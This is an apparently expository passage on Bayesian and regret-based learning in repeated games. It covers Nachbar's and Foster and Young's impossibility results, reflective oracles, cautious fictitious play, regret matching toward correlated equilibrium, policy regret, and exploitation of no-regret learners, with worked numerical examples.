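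Nachbar's general argument starts from the fact that in matching pennies, every deterministic strategy loses every round to some opposing strategy. A player who could learn to predict that opponent would do better. So a deterministic strategy can be optimal only if the player's beliefs practically exclude that opponent. But the list includes that opponent if it treats both players and both sides of the coin alike and contains simple variations of its own strategies. Randomizing doesn't help, because a random strategy is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it might produce is one too.

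The theorem covers many other games, though for some it requires impatient players. It applies, for example, to the list of all strategies that a finite computer program can carry out. The best response to a prior over that list is too complicated to be on it. Nachbar claims only that caution about the opponent is not enough to guarantee success, not that learning must fail or is even likely to fail.

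Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on the list. He finds that, under this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games.

### Rational players who cannot be predicted

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs. They add a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. Each player knows the exact size of only their own payoffs.

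Suppose the matcher wins $1.10 if both coins show heads and $1 if both show tails, and loses $1 otherwise. Heads and tails are equally good for the matcher only if it forecasts that the mismatcher will show heads with probability exactly 20/41, or about 0.488. At a forecast of 0.49, heads is better by 0.9 cents, so a rational matcher who considers only the current round plays heads for certain. A mismatcher who predicts this plays tails for certain, so the matcher's forecast is wrong.

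Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomizes, which requires that player to be exactly indifferent between actions. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so the players can have only finitely many forecasts. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that one of these forecasts makes a player exactly indifferent is zero.

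Foster and Young extend the argument to players with any degree of patience and any rule for learning from observed moves. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that players optimize exactly, so it doesn't cover players who randomize when two actions are almost equally good.

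### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's main result is a much larger class of strategies that contains its own best responses. Building such a class is hard partly because two programs can't predict each other if each has to simulate the other. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this problem with an imaginary device that any program may consult. The device reports whether a given program will output 1 with probability above a chosen threshold, even if that program also consults the device.

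Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the number the oracle didn't name. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the two outputs are equally likely, so it can answer 1 or 0 with equal probability. The program then outputs each with probability one half, which is the case in which the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

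Leike and colleagues' class consists of every program with access to the oracle. A Bayesian forecast that averages over the class is also in the class, and so is the best response to that forecast. The player queries the oracle for the action with the higher expected payoff and takes it. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may return a random answer, so the player can randomize, as matching pennies requires.

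This seems to be why Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the class. Nachbar assumes that a list with a randomizing strategy also contains a deterministic strategy that the randomizing one might produce, but this class typically lacks deterministic optimal strategies. The result also doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because it applies only to games that a program can compute, and almost no payoffs drawn from a continuous range are computable.

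The construction requires all the players to use the same oracle, which settles in advance which of the possible sets of mutually consistent beliefs they hold. No program can compute the oracle exactly. A program can approximate it ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close it has come.

The players must also know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesians who do not know that they are playing matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always plays heads. The mismatcher wins a third of the time and could double that by always playing tails. But under each player's prior, any change of strategy very probably leads to a payoff of zero forever, so neither tries one. This is the problem of untested beliefs again, even though both players have a grain of truth. If the players use Thompson sampling over the class instead, they explore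 enough to converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Hutter, Leike and Taylor, write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known, the 2016 paper's solution was not formulated or proved entirely correctly. They present a corrected solution.

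### Fictitious play and its cautious version

A much simpler approach is to assume that the opponent never learns. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, the learner forecasts the opponent's next move from the frequencies of past moves and plays the best response. This is Bayesian updating on the assumption that the opponent plays heads with the same unknown probability in every round, which is usually false when the opponent is also learning.

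Fictitious play is follow-the-leader with a prior added, so an opponent can exploit it in the same way. Suppose the learner is the matcher in matching pennies, and its prior is equivalent to having already seen one head and half a tail. If the opponent alternates tails and heads, starting with tails, the learner loses every round.

| Round | Opponent's coin | Forecast of heads | Fictitious play's choice | Cautious version's chance of a mismatch |
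|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | 0.67 | heads | 0.84 |
| 2 | heads | 0.40 | tails | 0.73 |
| 3 | tails | 0.57 | heads | 0.67 |
| 4 | heads | 0.44 | tails | 0.64 |
| 5 | tails | 0.55 | heads | 0.61 |
| 6 | heads | 0.46 | tails | 0.59 |

Fictitious play loses every round. The forecasts approach 0.5, which is the correct frequency, but each falls just on the wrong side of it.

Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, keep fictitious play's forecasts but change how the learner responds to them. The learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(κ × its expected payoff under the forecast). The last column of the table uses κ = 5, with one point for a match and zero for a mismatch. Over 1,000 rounds, the cautious learner loses about 504 on average, fictitious play loses all 1,000, and always playing heads would lose 500.

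Fudenberg and Levine prove that, whatever the opponent does, this learner earns nearly the most it could have against the observed frequencies of the opponent's actions. Ordinary fictitious play does as well only if it switches actions infrequently.

With a fixed κ, a small loss remains. Against an opponent who plays heads 70% of the time, a learner with κ = 5 plays heads only 88% of the time, so it loses about 4.8 more rounds per 100 than it would by always playing heads. The regret per round can go to zero only if κ grows. If κ grows in proportion to √t, the method becomes exponential weights with a falling learning rate, apart from the small effect of the prior. *Consistency of Vanishingly Smooth Fictitious Play* studies versions in which the randomization fades over time.

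Fictitious play can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose two players each win a dollar if their coins match, and both use fictitious play. If one starts by expecting heads and the other tails, with priors as strong as the one above, both switch between heads and tails every round and they never match. Each correctly believes that the other plays heads half the time, but neither notices the alternation.

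### Regret matching and correlated equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, present regret matching, a method that doesn't use forecasts. A player calculates how much more it would have earned by playing another action every time it played the action it has just played. It switches to the other action with a probability proportional to this regret, and does not switch to it if the regret is negative.

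Suppose the matcher has played ten rounds and chosen heads in six of them, including the last. In those six rounds the opponent showed heads twice and tails four times, so the matcher lost $2 overall. Playing tails instead would have won $2. The regret is the $4 difference, or 0.4 per round over all ten rounds. The matcher divides 0.4 by a constant, here 4, that is large enough to keep it from switching too readily. It therefore switches to tails with probability 0.1 and otherwise plays heads again.

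If every player follows this procedure, all these regrets go to zero, and the frequencies of the combinations played converge to the set of correlated equilibria. A distribution over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium if, when a mediator draws a combination from it and privately tells each player their own action, no player can gain by playing a different one. This is the same condition as each player having no regret for any action in the rounds where they used it.

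For example, suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. Each loses 10 points if they crash, gains one point by going while the other waits, and gets nothing for waiting. A traffic light that lets each go half the time is a correlated equilibrium, since a driver told to wait knows that the other is going. It is not a Nash equilibrium of the single crossing, because in a Nash equilibrium the drivers choose independently. If each went half the time without a signal, they would crash a quarter of the time.

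In regret matching, the shared history can coordinate the players as the traffic light does. The long-run frequencies of play need not converge to a single equilibrium or to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, so each of the four combinations of moves comes up a quarter of the time in the long run. This is compatible with Foster and Young's theorem, which is about predicting the next move, not long-run frequencies.

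Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the player needs to know only its own payoff function and the history of play. It doesn't need the opponents' payoffs or a prior. Their paper *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* adapts the method to players who know only their own available actions and the payoffs they have received.

### What regret leaves out

All these regrets take the opponent's past moves as fixed, although a different action might have changed what the opponent did next. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who always cooperates against tit for tat earns 30,000 points over 10,000 rounds, while one who always defects earns 10,004.

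The constant cooperator does better than the constant defector but has higher regret. Its regret is 20,000, because defecting against 10,000 cooperative moves would have earned 50,000. The constant defector has no regret, because cooperating against the moves it faced would have earned less.

A no-regret learner therefore has to defect almost all the time, because each time it cooperates, it earns at least one point less than it would have by defecting against the same move. Exponential weights guarantees an expected regret of at most 589 points here, so it cooperates in at most 589 rounds on average and earns less than 12,000 points. A Bayesian who gives some weight to tit for tat and the rest to constant defection recognizes tit for tat from the opponent's first move and can earn about 30,000.

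Policy regret corrects the comparison. It is the total the learner would have earned by playing one fixed action from the start, with the opponent reacting to it, minus what the learner earned. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates has no policy regret, while one who always defects has a policy regret of 19,996 points.

No method can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose one opponent cooperates forever if the learner cooperates on its first move and defects forever otherwise, and a second opponent does the reverse. However the learner chooses its first move, it has at least an even chance of causing permanent defection by one of the two.

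The learner can do better if the opponent remembers only the last few rounds. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of rounds, long enough to see how the opponent reacts, and treat each block as one round of a bandit problem. With blocks of length B, Exp3's regret over T rounds is of order √(TB), and the opponent's delayed reactions add a loss of order T/B. Blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds balance these two terms and keep the policy regret to order T^(2/3).

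That may still be slow for a short relationship. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, proposes judging learners instead by what he calls disappointment. His ultimate goal is near-optimal play against any partner within a few interactions.

### Exploiting a no-regret learner

An opponent who knows that the learner minimizes regret can also take advantage of this. In the next game, each cell gives the learner's payoff first and the opponent's second.

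| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays up | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Opponent plays down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

If the opponent commits to playing up and down with fixed probabilities, and the learner responds optimally, the opponent can earn at most zero. The opponent would like to play down while the learner plays right, but the learner prefers middle to right if the opponent plays down more than half the time.

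Suppose instead that the opponent plays up for 5,000 rounds and then down for 5,000. During the first half, left's total rises to 500 points and middle's falls to −5,000. In the second half, left loses its lead after 500 rounds. Middle now earns a point per round but catches up with right only at the end. A learner using exponential weights therefore plays right for most of the second half. With the learning rate tuned for 10,000 rounds, the opponent earns about 6,800 points.

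The learner meets its guarantee, since no single action would have done much better over the whole game. But in the second half, playing middle instead of right would have earned it one more point each time. The regrets in regret matching reflect this mistake because they compare each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which the learner played that action.

A learner who drives all of those regrets to zero against any opponent can't be exploited in this way. On average, each action the learner plays is a best response to the opponent's mix of moves in the rounds where the learner plays it. The opponent therefore earns no more in those rounds than it could by committing to that mix, if the learner breaks ties in the opponent's favour. Such a learner would still defect almost always against tit for tat, since it too takes the opponent's moves as fixed.
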